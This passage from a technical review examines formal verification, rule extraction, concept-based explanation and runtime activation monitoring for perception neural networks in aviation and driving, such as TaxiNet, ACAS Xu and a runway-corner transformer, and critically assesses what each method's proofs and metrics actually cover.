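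The network's structure may explain why some rivals were so much harder. Each final score is a weighted sum of the 32 activations, so a solver can easily calculate the largest lead a rival could have anywhere in the activation box. If no lead is possible, the proof is done. Otherwise, the solver has to work back through the convolutional layers to find out whether any picture could produce activations that give the rival a lead, and this step probably took most of the time.

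### What such a proof leaves out

The proof usually covers only part of the region where the rule applies. It covers the activation box, which lies inside that region because every supporting example satisfies the rule's conditions. If a rule requires neuron 4 to be above 0.7 and the highest value among the examples is 9, the rule still applies at 12, but the proof doesn't cover that value.

The input box restricts the proof further. The corner pixels of MNIST pictures are nearly always black. If they are black in all the supporting examples, a clear 5 with one grey speck in a corner is outside the box. The box also contains a huge number of pictures that look like nothing recognisable, because each pixel can take any value in its range regardless of its neighbours. The size of the box is therefore a poor guide to how many real pictures it contains, so an applicant should count the held-out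 pictures that fall inside both boxes.

The proof also covers only what the network will answer, not whether that answer is correct. If a picture of a 3 satisfies the conditions of the proved rule for 5, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it as a 5.

Finally, a solver analyses a file that describes the network, not the program that runs on the aircraft. In the MNIST example, Gopinath and colleagues extracted the rules from one file and ran the proof on a copy converted to ONNX, a common exchange format. An aircraft manufacturer would have to convert the network again, into code for the avionics processor. An error in either conversion could go unnoticed and make the proof irrelevant to the program on the aircraft.

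Even a perfect conversion leaves rounding errors, because many solvers reason about exact real numbers while processors round the result of each operation. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain how this complicates an annual contest between solvers. When a solver reports a counterexample, the organisers run it through a fixed reference program. If the output misses the reported violation by no more than 0.0001, the solver gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result as a refutation of another solver's proof. They acknowledge that results this close to the boundary can depend on the numerical details of how the network runs. An applicant can reduce the problem by proving a stronger statement, for example that the right class leads by at least 0.01.

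Solvers can also have bugs. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards only 10 for a right one. For a certification authority too, a false proof is much worse than no proof.

### Splitting a proof at a middle layer

Engineers often want to prove that a condition A on the input guarantees a property B of the output. (These letters no longer stand for the toy network's scores.) A rule's precondition σ at a middle layer can serve as a stepping stone:

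if A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B, then A ⇒ B

The first proof needs only the layers up to σ, and the second can focus on the layers after it. Suppose a network has ten ReLU neurons before the middle layer and ten after it. These twenty neurons have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of on and off. Two separate proofs have to cover at most 2¹⁰ combinations each, or 2,048 in total.

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues tried this with Reluplex, an older solver, on one of the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the three properties they chose requires the network to output "clear of conflict" under certain conditions. In the first, the other aircraft is between 36,000 and 60,760 feet away and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, and both aircraft's speeds are within set limits.

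| Property | Direct proof | Split proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | Not finished after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | About 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

For the first property, the recorded data contained 195 inputs that met condition A and for which the network gave the right answer. All of them satisfied one rule at the fifth layer. The solver couldn't prove the rule in the form the tree had found. Gopinath and colleagues had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons before the solver could prove σ ⇒ B, which took five minutes. Proving that A guarantees this stricter σ took another two minutes.

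The same rule covered only 5,276 of 7,618 recorded inputs for the second property and 256 of 441 for the third, so these properties could not be split as simply. The researchers first proved each property for the on/off patterns that those inputs had produced, then divided up the rest of the input region. They ran many of these checks in parallel, and the later times in the table are for the longest single job. The total computing time was higher, so the comparison with the direct proofs makes the method look faster than it was. But for the second property, the direct approach had produced no result after 12 hours.

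A proof of σ ⇒ B can in principle be reused for every input condition that should lead to the same output. In this case, reuse saved less work than this suggests, because only the stricter form of the rule implied the output.

Splitting also requires someone to write down A. This is easy for ACAS Xu, whose network has five inputs with a physical meaning, such as distance and speed, but nobody can write "the aircraft is two metres left of the centreline" as a condition on pixels. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest benchmark that avoids this problem by placing a picture generator in front of a taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A solver can then check a range of positions, but the proof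 covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it excludes the aircraft's shadow if the generator never draws it.

### The pixels that fix an output

An engineer can also start from one input and ask which parts of it were enough to determine the output. Gopinath and colleagues did this for an ACAS Xu input that satisfied a rule at the second layer. They dropped the input's values one at a time, as long as the solver confirmed that the rule's precondition still followed, and found that neither aircraft's speed mattered. The other aircraft is eight nautical miles directly behind and flying almost the opposite way, so the two are moving apart at any speed and "clear of conflict" is a sensible answer. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property of the network and said they hadn't known about it.

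For pictures, dropping a value completely is usually too strict, because a network that has to give the same answer whatever happens to half the pixels will rarely do so. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, therefore limit how far the other pixels may change. Let x be a picture, f(x) the network's output and E a set of pixels. E is a robust explanation if

for every picture x′ that equals x on E and differs from x by at most ε in every other pixel: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

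For a network that chooses a class, δ is zero, so the class must stay the same. For a taxiing network, someone has to choose δ in metres. The explanation is "optimal" if every pixel in E is needed, meaning that releasing any one of them along with the pixels outside E allows a change that breaks the condition.

The algorithm releases the pixels one at a time. After each release, the solver checks whether changing the released pixels can change the output by more than δ. If it can't, the pixel stays released. If it can, the pixel goes into the explanation, and the solver's counterexample shows one way to change the output. A picture with 784 pixels therefore takes 784 checks.

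In the two-neuron network, the explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm releases the inputs. The network answers A for the input (0.9, 0.3), and each input may change by up to 0.3 within the range from 0 to 1. If the algorithm releases x₁ first, the answer stays A. When it also releases x₂, the solver can find (0.6, 0.6), where A scores 0 and B scores 0.2, so x₂ becomes the explanation. If the algorithm releases x₂ first, the answer also stays A, and x₁ becomes the explanation. Both explanations are correct and optimal, but an engineer who sees only one could wrongly conclude that the other input doesn't matter.

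An "optimal" explanation also isn't necessarily the smallest. To find small explanations, Wu and colleagues change each pixel separately, measure how much the network's output changes, and then release the least influential pixels first. For a small MNIST network, this reduced the average explanation from 294 pixels to 181.

The researchers also compared VeriX with Anchors, a popular method that divides a picture into segments and selects those that seem sufficient for the network's answer. Anchors took 13 seconds per MNIST picture, compared with 175 for VeriX, but its explanations averaged 495 pixels and often didn't hold. When the researchers overlaid each explanation on 1,000 other pictures, the network gave the same answer every time for only 37 of 100 explanations. This test is harsher than the small changes that VeriX allows, so the two methods' guarantees aren't directly comparable,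 but it shows that segments that seem sufficient may not be.

### VeriX on the taxiing network

Wu and colleagues trained their own taxiing network, with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, to estimate cross-track distance from greyscale images of 27 by 54 pixels. They allowed the pixels outside each explanation to change by 5% and found that the explanations mostly followed the centreline and the more distant line at the side of the taxiway. Some also included an empty area at the bottom centre of the image. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to detect where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present.

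An engineer would hope for this kind of evidence, and unlike a heat map, it comes with a proof. But the proof applies to one picture at a time. The paper's six examples have errors of 0.2 metres or less, while the network's average error on test pictures was 0.824 metres. Explanations of the bad estimates would be more useful for finding the network's faults.

Wu and colleagues also conclude too much from the proof. They suggest that a modest change in brightness, for instance from the weather, would not compromise taxiing. But a change in the weather affects all the pixels, including those on the centreline, and the proof assumes that the pixels in the explanation stay exactly the same. To support the claim about brightness, they would need a proof that lets every pixel change.

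### Why checking rules is hard

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), Wurm shows that checking whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. There is therefore always evidence against a false rule that a computer can check quickly, but nobody knows a general way to give evidence for a true rule that is equally quick to check. A method that could quickly check every rule would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems.

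One of these problems is showing that a logical formula has no solution. Wurm translates such a formula into a network whose inputs represent the formula's variables and whose output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every part of the formula. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is then true exactly when the formula has no solution. Wurm's preconditions are about the input, but the same difficulty applies to activation rules because a network's first layer can copy its inputs.

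Wurm also considers whether a set of rules is consistent and whether it determines the output for every input. An applicant would like to show both before presenting the rules as a description of the network, but each is at least as hard to check as whether a rule holds.

These are worst-case results, so a particular rule for a particular network may still be easy to prove, as the 15-second proof shows. But an applicant can't know beforehand how long a proof will take, or count on it finishing.

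### How large a network solvers can handle

The 2025 contest gives an idea of the networks that researchers now try to analyse:

| Benchmark | Adjustable numbers | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Taxiing with generated pictures | 203,000 | 4 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifiers | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 |

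A TaxiNet with two million adjustable numbers is well within this range of sizes. But solvers can handle the larger networks partly because the properties being proved are modest. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel change. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture, and the benchmark's designers made the networks unusually small so that solvers might succeed. An applicant who hears that a solver can handle a network with 138 million adjustable numbers should ask which property it proved.

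Prophecy might benefit from a solver other than Marabou, which is not among the seven tools ranked in 2025 or the 13 that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. α,β-CROWN won in both years. It calculates a range for each neuron's value on a graphics processor, and divides the problem into cases only when these ranges are too wide to settle it. Such solvers normally take conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, but an activation rule's precondition applies to neurons in the middle of the network. To check such a rule, engineers can add its neurons to the network's outputs. The taxiing benchmark uses a similar method to compare the network's output with its input.

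Pixel-level explanations take more computation than a single proof because they need one check per pixel. For the taxiing pictures, Wu and colleagues needed about two minutes per explanation with a network of 20 hidden neurons, and almost two and a half hours with a small convolutional network. They could analyse a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU neurons only by using a faster method that sometimes returns no answer. When that happens, the pixel is added to the explanation, which is still correct but can be much larger than necessary. On MNIST, this method increased the average explanation size from 181 pixels to 331.

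Newer methods need less computing time. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cuts the time on MNIST by 90% and the size of explanations for traffic signs by 38%. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) handles timeouts by separating the pixels for which the solver found a counterexample from those it couldn't decide. For an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, the ordinary explanation covered so much of the picture that it was useless, but the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part and pointed to a recognisable change from one digit to another. An applicant who uses this method should also report the undecided pixels, because nobody has shown whether they matter.

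### Proving patterns instead of neighbourhoods

Most proofs about image networks concern a neighbourhood, meaning all pictures that differ from a given picture by at most ε in any pixel. Geng and colleagues report that these neighbourhoods cover 0% of test images, so the proofs are of little help with new pictures. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the largest ε in the 2021 contest was 0.05. One MNIST test image of a 1 differed from the closest training image by 0.53 in at least one pixel. Changing that training image by only 0.2 made the network classify it as an 8, so no true proof around the training image could cover the test image.

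They proved statements about activation patterns instead. Their pattern for the digit 1 fits 84% of the test images of a 1. It uses δ = 0.99, where δ is the share of training images for which a neuron must be in the same state, not the output tolerance in VeriX. Marabou proved that the network, which had four layers of 256 neurons, classifies every possible image that fits the pattern as a 1, however far the image is from the training images. Unlike Prophecy's boxes, this proof covers the whole precondition. The paper's abstract gives the 84% as a share of the MNIST data, but the figure applies only to the digit 1.

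The looser pattern with δ = 1 fits 99% of the test images of a 1, but the proof no longer works. Even within 0.2 of one training image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine other digits. It found counterexamples for four and timed out on three. Geng and colleagues proved that no image fits two patterns when δ = 0.99, but they could construct images that fit the looser patterns of any two digits.

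They also combined patterns with neighbourhoods. They took seven MNIST cases from the contest in which a small change was known to fool the network, and considered only changed pictures that still fit the pattern. With δ = 0.99, they could prove all seven cases for changes up to 0.05 and six of them up to 0.3. The pictures that fooled the network still fool it, so it is no more robust, but the proof no longer has to cover them because they don't fit the pattern. The result is useful in operation only if something checks each picture against the pattern and flags those that don't fit.

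*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* reports that patterns with far fewer neurons can extend the provable neighbourhoods by several orders of magnitude. This would also increase coverage, because a pattern with fewer conditions fits more pictures.

Results on colour photographs were weaker. For a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 ReLU neurons, Geng and colleagues checked only one rival class per picture. With changes of up to 0.12 and the strictest pattern they tried, δ = 0.9, they proved three of seven cases. On MNIST, only 8% of the test images matched patterns that strict.

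## Giving the neurons a meaning people can check

Marabou could partly prove a rule with 15 on/off conditions for the digit 2, but an assessor who reads those conditions still won't know what in the picture made the network answer 2. A certification file needs statements such as "the network has detected the centreline". To produce such statements, some researchers start with features that people can name and look for neurons that indicate them. Others break the activations down into recurring patterns and then try to work out what each pattern means.

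### Rules for features people can name

Feature-guided analysis extracts rules with the same decision-tree procedure as Prophecy, but with different labels. An engineer marks each picture for a feature, such as "shadow present" or "shadow absent", and the resulting rules have the form

conditions on neurons ⇒ the picture shows the feature

A solver can't prove such a rule, just as it can't prove Prophecy's rules for "the answer is right", so the evidence always comes from counting how often the rule holds on labelled pictures.

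The method's developers tried it in 2023 on the 24-layer TaxiNet, using 450 labelled pictures, and on YOLOv4-Tiny, a network that finds objects in road scenes, using 4,000. For each feature, they kept the rule that covered the most training pictures. A later replication, *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, restates their results, including these for TaxiNet:

| Feature | Conditions | Precision on new pictures | Recall on new pictures |
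|---|---|---|---|
| Centreline present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| Centreline absent | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| Shadow absent | 3 | 97% | 100% |
| Aircraft on the line | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| No skid marks | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Some of these rules are short and good. But the rule for "centreline absent" missed 88% of the pictures without a centreline, which an engineer most needs to find because the network has no line to follow. The rule for "no skid marks" had only five supporting pictures in training and found none of the test pictures without skid marks. With 450 pictures and twelve features, some features were bound to have very few examples.

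The TaxiNet rules had an average recall of 61.9% over all twelve features. The rules for the road-scene network's eight features had an average recall of 32.1%. The best of those eight rules, for "vehicle present", had a precision of 91%, which may not mean much if nearly every street picture contains a vehicle.

### The replication of 2025

People outside the original team could not easily check these figures because TaxiNet belongs to Boeing, the code was not public, and the developers had not shared their retrained road-scene network. The replication team therefore wrote its own code for the method and tried it on two public datasets: the handwritten digits of MNIST, and microscope images of three types of lymphoma, a blood cancer. This tested whether the method works on other data, but not whether the TaxiNet figures are right.

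For MNIST, the team defined 14 features: the ten digits, two pairs that look alike (2 and 7, 6 and 9), digits with a straight line (1, 4 and 7) and digits with a circle (0, 6, 8 and 9). For lymphoma, it used the three types and their three pairs. It removed the training pictures that the network had misclassified, grew a separate tree for each feature and layer, and kept the rule with the highest recall. The averages on new pictures were as follows, with the 2023 results for comparison:

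| Data | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2025) | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma (2025) | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |
| TaxiNet (2023) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Road scenes (2023) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |

The replication achieved its much higher precision on much easier features, though the team concludes that its results confirm the method's maturity. Each feature is a class that the network was trained to output, or a group of such classes, whereas nobody trained TaxiNet to output "shadow". At least eight of the 14 MNIST rules set their conditions on the network's ten final scores. The rule for the digit 1, for example, first requires the score for 1 to be above 4.34. Like Prophecy's rule for the digit 5, this mostly restates how the network picks its answer.

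The lymphoma labels have a different weakness. Doctors had labelled whole images, which the team cut into small patches. The team labelled the patches with a network from the same publication as the networks it was analysing, and kept only patches that this network classified with a score above 95%. The 99.4% therefore partly measures whether closely related networks agree on clear cases.

A rule with 23 conditions is also hard to read. The team considers its rules compact enough for engineers to interpret, but did not test this with any engineers.

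### What changes the recall

The replication is more useful as evidence that recall varies between networks. On MNIST, average recall was 60%, 76% and 82% for three different networks. On lymphoma, it rose from 46% to 84% when the team switched to a version of the network with dropout, while precision hardly changed. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches neurons off so that the network can't depend on a few of them.

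The choice of training pictures also affected recall. Average recall ranged from 75% to 85% when the team trained one MNIST design on seven different selections of the data, and from 67% to 90% across five selections for lymphoma. Recall for individual features could change even more. When the team had to retrain the MNIST network to run it with a different software version, recall rose from 50% to 71% for "circle" and from 75% to 93% for "2 and 7".

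The team also tried all 375 possible groups of two, three or four digits. The groups easiest to find in the activations are not always the ones a person would choose. The best was 0 and 6, with a recall of 98%, which makes sense because both are round. But 1 and 6 reached 94%, ahead of 6 and 9 (88%) and the group of all digits with a circle (71%).

The method can only find features on the list, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide what to label. If nobody had labelled shadows in the TaxiNet pictures, none of the rules would have included them, and the results would not have shown that a feature was missing. The twelve TaxiNet features are five properties with two or three values each, so they leave out most of what a camera records at an airport.

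### Joining rules to cover more pictures

Low recall is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Formica and colleagues joined several rules from one tree with "or" and tested this method on the same two datasets. On the lymphoma network with the lowest recall, joining ten rules raised average recall from 54% to 85%, while precision fell from 99.6% to 98.9%. Recall rose most for MNIST digits with a straight line, from 28% to 85%. A single path through the tree probably captures only one of the three digits in this group, or one way of writing it, so covering the group takes several paths.

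Single rules from a different MNIST network reached an average recall of 85.5%, about the same as ten joined rules from the first network.

Formica and colleagues did not test any aircraft or road images. On MNIST, nearly every rule already had a precision above 99%, so adding weaker ones did little harm. TaxiNet's rule for "aircraft on the line" was wrong in 86.5% of the cases it covered, and combining it with rules that have even less support is unlikely to help.

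### Present in the network but not used

Even a perfect feature rule leaves open whether the feature affects the output. Suppose a layer has two neurons, where h₁ measures how far the painted line is from the middle of the picture and h₂ measures how dark the aircraft's shadow is. The rule "h₂ above 0.5 implies shadow present" is right for every picture. Now consider two possible output layers:

y = 2h₁

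y = 2h₁ + 0.5h₂

The shadow has no effect on the first network's estimate, but a shadow with h₂ = 1 shifts the second network's estimate by half a metre. The rule, its precision and its recall are the same for both networks.

To tell these networks apart, an engineer has to change something and observe the output. Fremont and colleagues changed the pictures by turning off shadows in the simulator. An engineer can also set h₂ to zero and run the remaining layers. The label "shadow neuron" would be correct in both networks, but it helps explain the steering only in the second.

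### Concepts in pedestrian detectors

Researchers in the car industry usually call such features "concepts". In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) checked whether concepts were consistent with a network's output. Schwalbe and Wirth worked at Continental, a large supplier of car parts. The team attached small models to two already trained object detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet, to detect eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles from the detectors' activations.

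Each of these models calculates a weighted sum of the activations at one place in the picture and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Doing this everywhere produces a rough map of where the detector has registered, for example, an arm. The researchers then tested the rule that body parts belong to a person. If *a* is the value for "body part here" and *b* is the value for "person here", one version of the rule has the truth value

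1 − a + a·b

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.95, the value is 0.96, so the rule holds. If b is 0.2 instead, the value drops to 0.28, which suggests that the detector has registered part of a person but not reported the person. Once the concept models exist, the check needs no labels, so it can also run on new pictures.

The concept models were the weak part. Their accuracy is usually measured as the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the total area the two cover together. This score ranged from 0.12 for wrists to 0.42 for eyes with Mask R-CNN, and from 0.06 for ankles to 0.30 for eyes with EfficientDet. When the rule fails, the detector may have missed a person, or the concept model may have marked an arm where there is none.

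Schwalbe and colleagues write that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors. The results for whole images are more modest. The researchers measured these results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect alarm gives 1. The best versions of the rule reached 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.70 for EfficientDet.

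The rule was more helpful for choosing pictures for people to look at. In the pictures with the worst values, the researchers found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, and that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. Engineers can respond by adding such pictures to the training data.

### When the background supplies the evidence

A concept model learns from examples, so it can also learn other features that those examples share. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, using seven networks and sets of 20 and 50 concepts. They cut objects out of pictures, pasted them onto new backgrounds and measured how well the concept models still found the objects.

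The overlap score varied with the background. With the standard method, cars scored 11% higher than average in front of fields, 7% lower on roads and 28% lower in front of machinery. Street signs scored 10% lower on roads, which is odd because they normally stand beside roads.

The researchers warn in particular about animals on roads, because a concept model trained on animals in fields might rely partly on the grass to recognize them. Their figures give little support for this example. On roads, the score for red foxes was only 0.9% below average, and the scores for cows and horses were within 0.2% of average. The general warning still holds, since scores changed much more for other combinations.

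The method of Schwalbe and colleagues also helps find the source of a bias. They retrained the concept models on pictures with random backgrounds. If a retrained model works equally well on all backgrounds, the problem was in the examples that defined the concept. If it still does badly on some, the network itself may mix the object with its surroundings. They found that retraining removed part of the bias.

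The same mistake can happen with taxiway pictures. If most pictures labelled "shadow present" come from sunny afternoons, a rule meant to detect shadows may be detecting bright concrete instead. An engineer with a simulator can check which it is by adding a shadow to a dull picture and removing one from a bright picture.

### Borrowing names from a vision-language model

Labelling pictures by hand is slow, and a model such as CLIP already connects pictures with words. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to write requirements for another network in terms of concepts and check them formally. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to find out why a network makes mistakes. Both papers analyse classifiers trained on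 RIVAL10, a set of everyday pictures in ten classes, such as trucks, cats and planes.

CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. The network under study has its own internal numbers, so Hu and colleagues first learned a translation. If f(x) is the network's list for picture x and g(x) is CLIP's, they looked for the matrix M and the constants d that minimise the average of

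‖M·f(x) + d − g(x)‖²

They then compared the translated list with captions for 18 concepts, six of which apply to trucks and twelve of which don't. For a truck, each of the six should match better than each of the twelve, which gives 72 comparisons. For example, "metallic" should match better than "ears". Comparisons that fail much more often for misclassified trucks than for correctly classified ones point to concepts the network handles badly.

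The translation can also help locate a fault. If CLIP's own classifier gets the right answer from the translated list, the network probably extracted the right features and made its mistake in the last layer. By this test, about 60% of ordinary mistakes came from the last layer and 40% from the layers before it. The test assumes that the translation is accurate and that CLIP classifies the original picture correctly.

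However, the translation can add meaning that the network lacks. If a network's internal numbers record only which of the ten classes a picture belongs to, the best translation would turn "truck" into the average of CLIP's lists for trucks. That average is closer to "metallic" than to "ears", so the comparison would succeed even though the network has no information about metal. A formal proof based on such a translation would have the same flaw.

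CLIP may also not cover the concepts that a taxiing network needs. It was trained on captioned images, and people who caption pictures of airports rarely mention how far the aircraft is from the centreline. A taxiing network depends on this kind of geometry. Before using CLIP's names for such a network, an applicant would have to test them on labelled taxiway pictures, which brings back some of the labelling work that the method was meant to avoid.

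### Directions instead of neurons

Valentin and colleagues begin with the activations of a network that helps an aircraft land, whereas the previous methods all begin with a list of names. The network estimates the positions of the runway's four corners from a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Another program can then use these positions to calculate where the aircraft is.

Their network is a vision transformer, which divides the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and processes them together. It produces a list of 384 numbers, *z*, for each of the 256 patches, describing what the network has extracted there. To find a corner, the last step scores each patch by multiplying each number in *z* by its own weight, from a list *w*, and adding up the products. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the estimated position is the average of the patches'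 centres, weighted by these shares.

This last step has only about 1,500 adjustable numbers, so the network must do nearly all the processing before it, which makes the patches' lists a sensible place to look for an explanation. On test pictures, the median error was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4. Valentin and colleagues consider the median acceptable, but they point out that errors above two pixels can make the aircraft's calculated position wrong by hundreds of metres.

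In large transformers, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so naming neurons one by one doesn't work well. A concept is more likely to correspond to a direction, which is a fixed combination of all 384 numbers. If *d₁₇* were the direction for painted stripes and *d₃₀₂* the one for haze, a patch showing stripes on a hazy day might have the list

z ≈ 2.1·d₁₇ + 0.6·d₃₀₂

Nobody knows the directions in advance. Valentin and colleagues find them with dictionary learning. They put about 237,000 lists from the test pictures side by side in a table Z and look for a dictionary D of 512 directions and a table of amounts X that solve

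minimise ‖Z − D·X‖², with at most 8 non-zero amounts for each list

Without the limit of eight, almost any set of directions could reproduce the lists, and each direction would mean little on its own. The K-SVD algorithm alternates between picking up to eight of the current directions for each list and, with those choices fixed, adjusting the directions to fit the lists better. The finished dictionary reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the lists.

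### Sorting directions into content and style

Valentin and colleagues call a direction "content" if it concerns something relevant to the task, such as runway edges or threshold markings, and "style" if it concerns appearance, such as haze or colour. They sort the directions automatically, using pictures from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two collections of satellite images, which show the same kind of scene in different ways. A direction that appears equally often in all four sources counts as content.

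For each direction, the researchers calculate the share of each source's patches in which it is active. They then divide the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. A direction active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches scores 0.14, while one active in 18%, 1%, 1% and 0% scores 1.5. They label directions below the median score as content and those above it as style.

Using the median as the cutoff makes half the directions "content" by definition. A network that had learned almost nothing except the quirks of each image source would still have as many of them as a good network.

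The test also checks only whether a direction is common to all sources, not whether it relates to the runway. The network described earlier that navigates by the edge of the grass would pass, because grass grows beside runways in all four sources. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that if all the sources show clear skies, a direction for clear skies counts as content.

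As a further check, Valentin and colleagues display the patches in which a direction is most active. Four content directions responded to features such as threshold markings, edges of the tarmac and the horizon, and four style directions responded to textures and rendering faults. A reviewer can look at these pictures directly, which is an advantage over a table of thresholds. But they show only eight of 512 directions, with four patches each, and they describe the selection as slightly curated. A direction whose four strongest patches show threshold stripes may respond to any pattern of light and dark bars, including a pedestrian crossing, and a person naming it from those patches could not tell.

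### How much the output depends on content

To measure how much the corner estimates rely on each direction, Valentin and colleagues multiply two numbers:

score = ‖W·d‖ × average size of the direction's amount

The first is large if the weights of the last step, W, respond strongly to the direction. The second is large if the direction is active often and strongly. Content directions received 81.7% of the total score and style directions 18.3%. The paper's abstract describes the content share as "almost all" of the weight, which overstates it.

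Valentin and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch, without the main version's general image training. Its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, but its content share of 79.8% was statistically indistinguishable from the main version's. As they note, the share therefore can't be used to tell which of two networks is better at the task.

The score also has a mathematical weakness, because softmax depends only on the differences between patches. If two patches have values of 2 and 0, their shares are 88% and 12%. If haze adds 3 to both values, the shares stay the same. A direction that is equally active across the whole picture therefore has no effect on the estimated corner, but it can still have a high score. So some of the content in the 81.7% and some of the style in the 18.3% may not affect the estimate.

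The share to expect by chance is also unclear. Half the directions are content, but if these also tend to be the more active ones, they would get well over half of the score even with random weights in the last step. Valentin and colleagues don't report a comparison with random weights. A more direct test would be to remove a direction from the patches' lists and measure how far the corners move, but they leave this for future work.

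### The out-of-model-scope detector

The dictionary can also serve as an alarm. Valentin and colleagues call a picture "out of model scope" if the network has not found the features it needs, even though the picture looks normal and the estimate seems plausible. Their detector first averages the patches' lists, giving more weight to the patches that mattered most for the corners. It then finds the directions present in this average, again at most eight, and calculates

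probability that the picture is in scope = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

Each *a* is 1 if its direction is present and 0 if not, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The constant *b* can't be positive, so the detector leans towards rejecting a picture with no familiar direction present. Finding a direction can't count against the picture, because the weights β can't be negative. If *b* is −3 and two directions each have a weight of 2, the probability is 27% with one of them present and 73% with both.

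The training procedure penalises large weights, so most of them end up at zero. In the example Valentin and colleagues highlight, 34 of the 512 directions remained, and 78% of these were content directions. The detector's AUROC was 0.96. An engineer can read the whole detector as a list of 34 items and, when it rejects a picture, see which were missing, whereas most detectors of unusual inputs give only a number.

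The 0.96 comes from an artificial dataset, though. The in-scope pictures were ordinary ones with the runway in view. For the out-of-scope pictures, the researchers cropped the same images differently so that all four runway corners were outside the frame. The detector therefore learned to tell whether a runway's corners are in view, which is much easier than telling whether the network has located them correctly. The researchers didn't test it on snow, glare or a partly hidden runway, or compare it with a simpler detector on the same pictures.

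In a real landing system, another program would first have to find the runway and crop the camera image. Valentin and colleagues assume that such a program exists. Their test therefore mainly shows that the detector could flag failures in this earlier step, which would be useful, but these failures are a small part of what can go wrong.

### Does this meet EASA's request?

According to Valentin and colleagues, EASA guidance identifies three things to monitor in operation: the input, the output and the system's own "situation representation". They argue that the third had no established monitor and that theirs fills the gap. They base this argument on human-factors objectives (prefix HF) rather than on the nine objectives for development explainability.

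Valentin and colleagues take "situation representation" to mean the numbers in one layer of one network. In guidance about people working with AI, the term could instead mean the system's overall picture of events, such as which runway the aircraft is approaching and how far away it is. Their reading is therefore less certain than they suggest. The two meanings are related, but an applicant would need the authority to agree that monitoring the numbers counts as monitoring the system's overall picture.

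Even if the researchers' interpretation is right, the detector checks only whether certain features are present, not whether the network has combined them correctly. About 64% of the pictures in their dataset come from airports with parallel runways, so the researchers painted a small coloured square in the corner of these pictures to show which runway the network should use. If the network failed to use the square and marked the corners of the neighbouring runway, it would still have detected edges, markings and tarmac. The detector would therefore probably accept the picture even though the aircraft was lining up with the wrong runway.

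## Using rules as alarms in operation

Engineers can also use the rules they extract before approval to monitor the network in operation. For each new picture, a runtime monitor compares the network's activations with stored rules or patterns and labels the output "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". Because the true answer is unknown at that moment, the label only indicates whether the activations resemble those that accompanied right or wrong answers in the past.

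### Storing the patterns seen in training

An early design for automated driving needs only examples of right answers. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build the monitor as follows:

1. After training, they run the network on its training pictures again and record which neurons in a layer near the output are on and which are off.
2. For each class, they store the patterns of the pictures that the network classified correctly.
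3. They add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons.
4. In operation, the monitor looks for the new picture's pattern in the set for the class that the network has chosen, and raises an alarm if the pattern isn't there.

The data structure that holds the patterns makes this search fast but becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the researchers monitor only the neurons that most influence the output.

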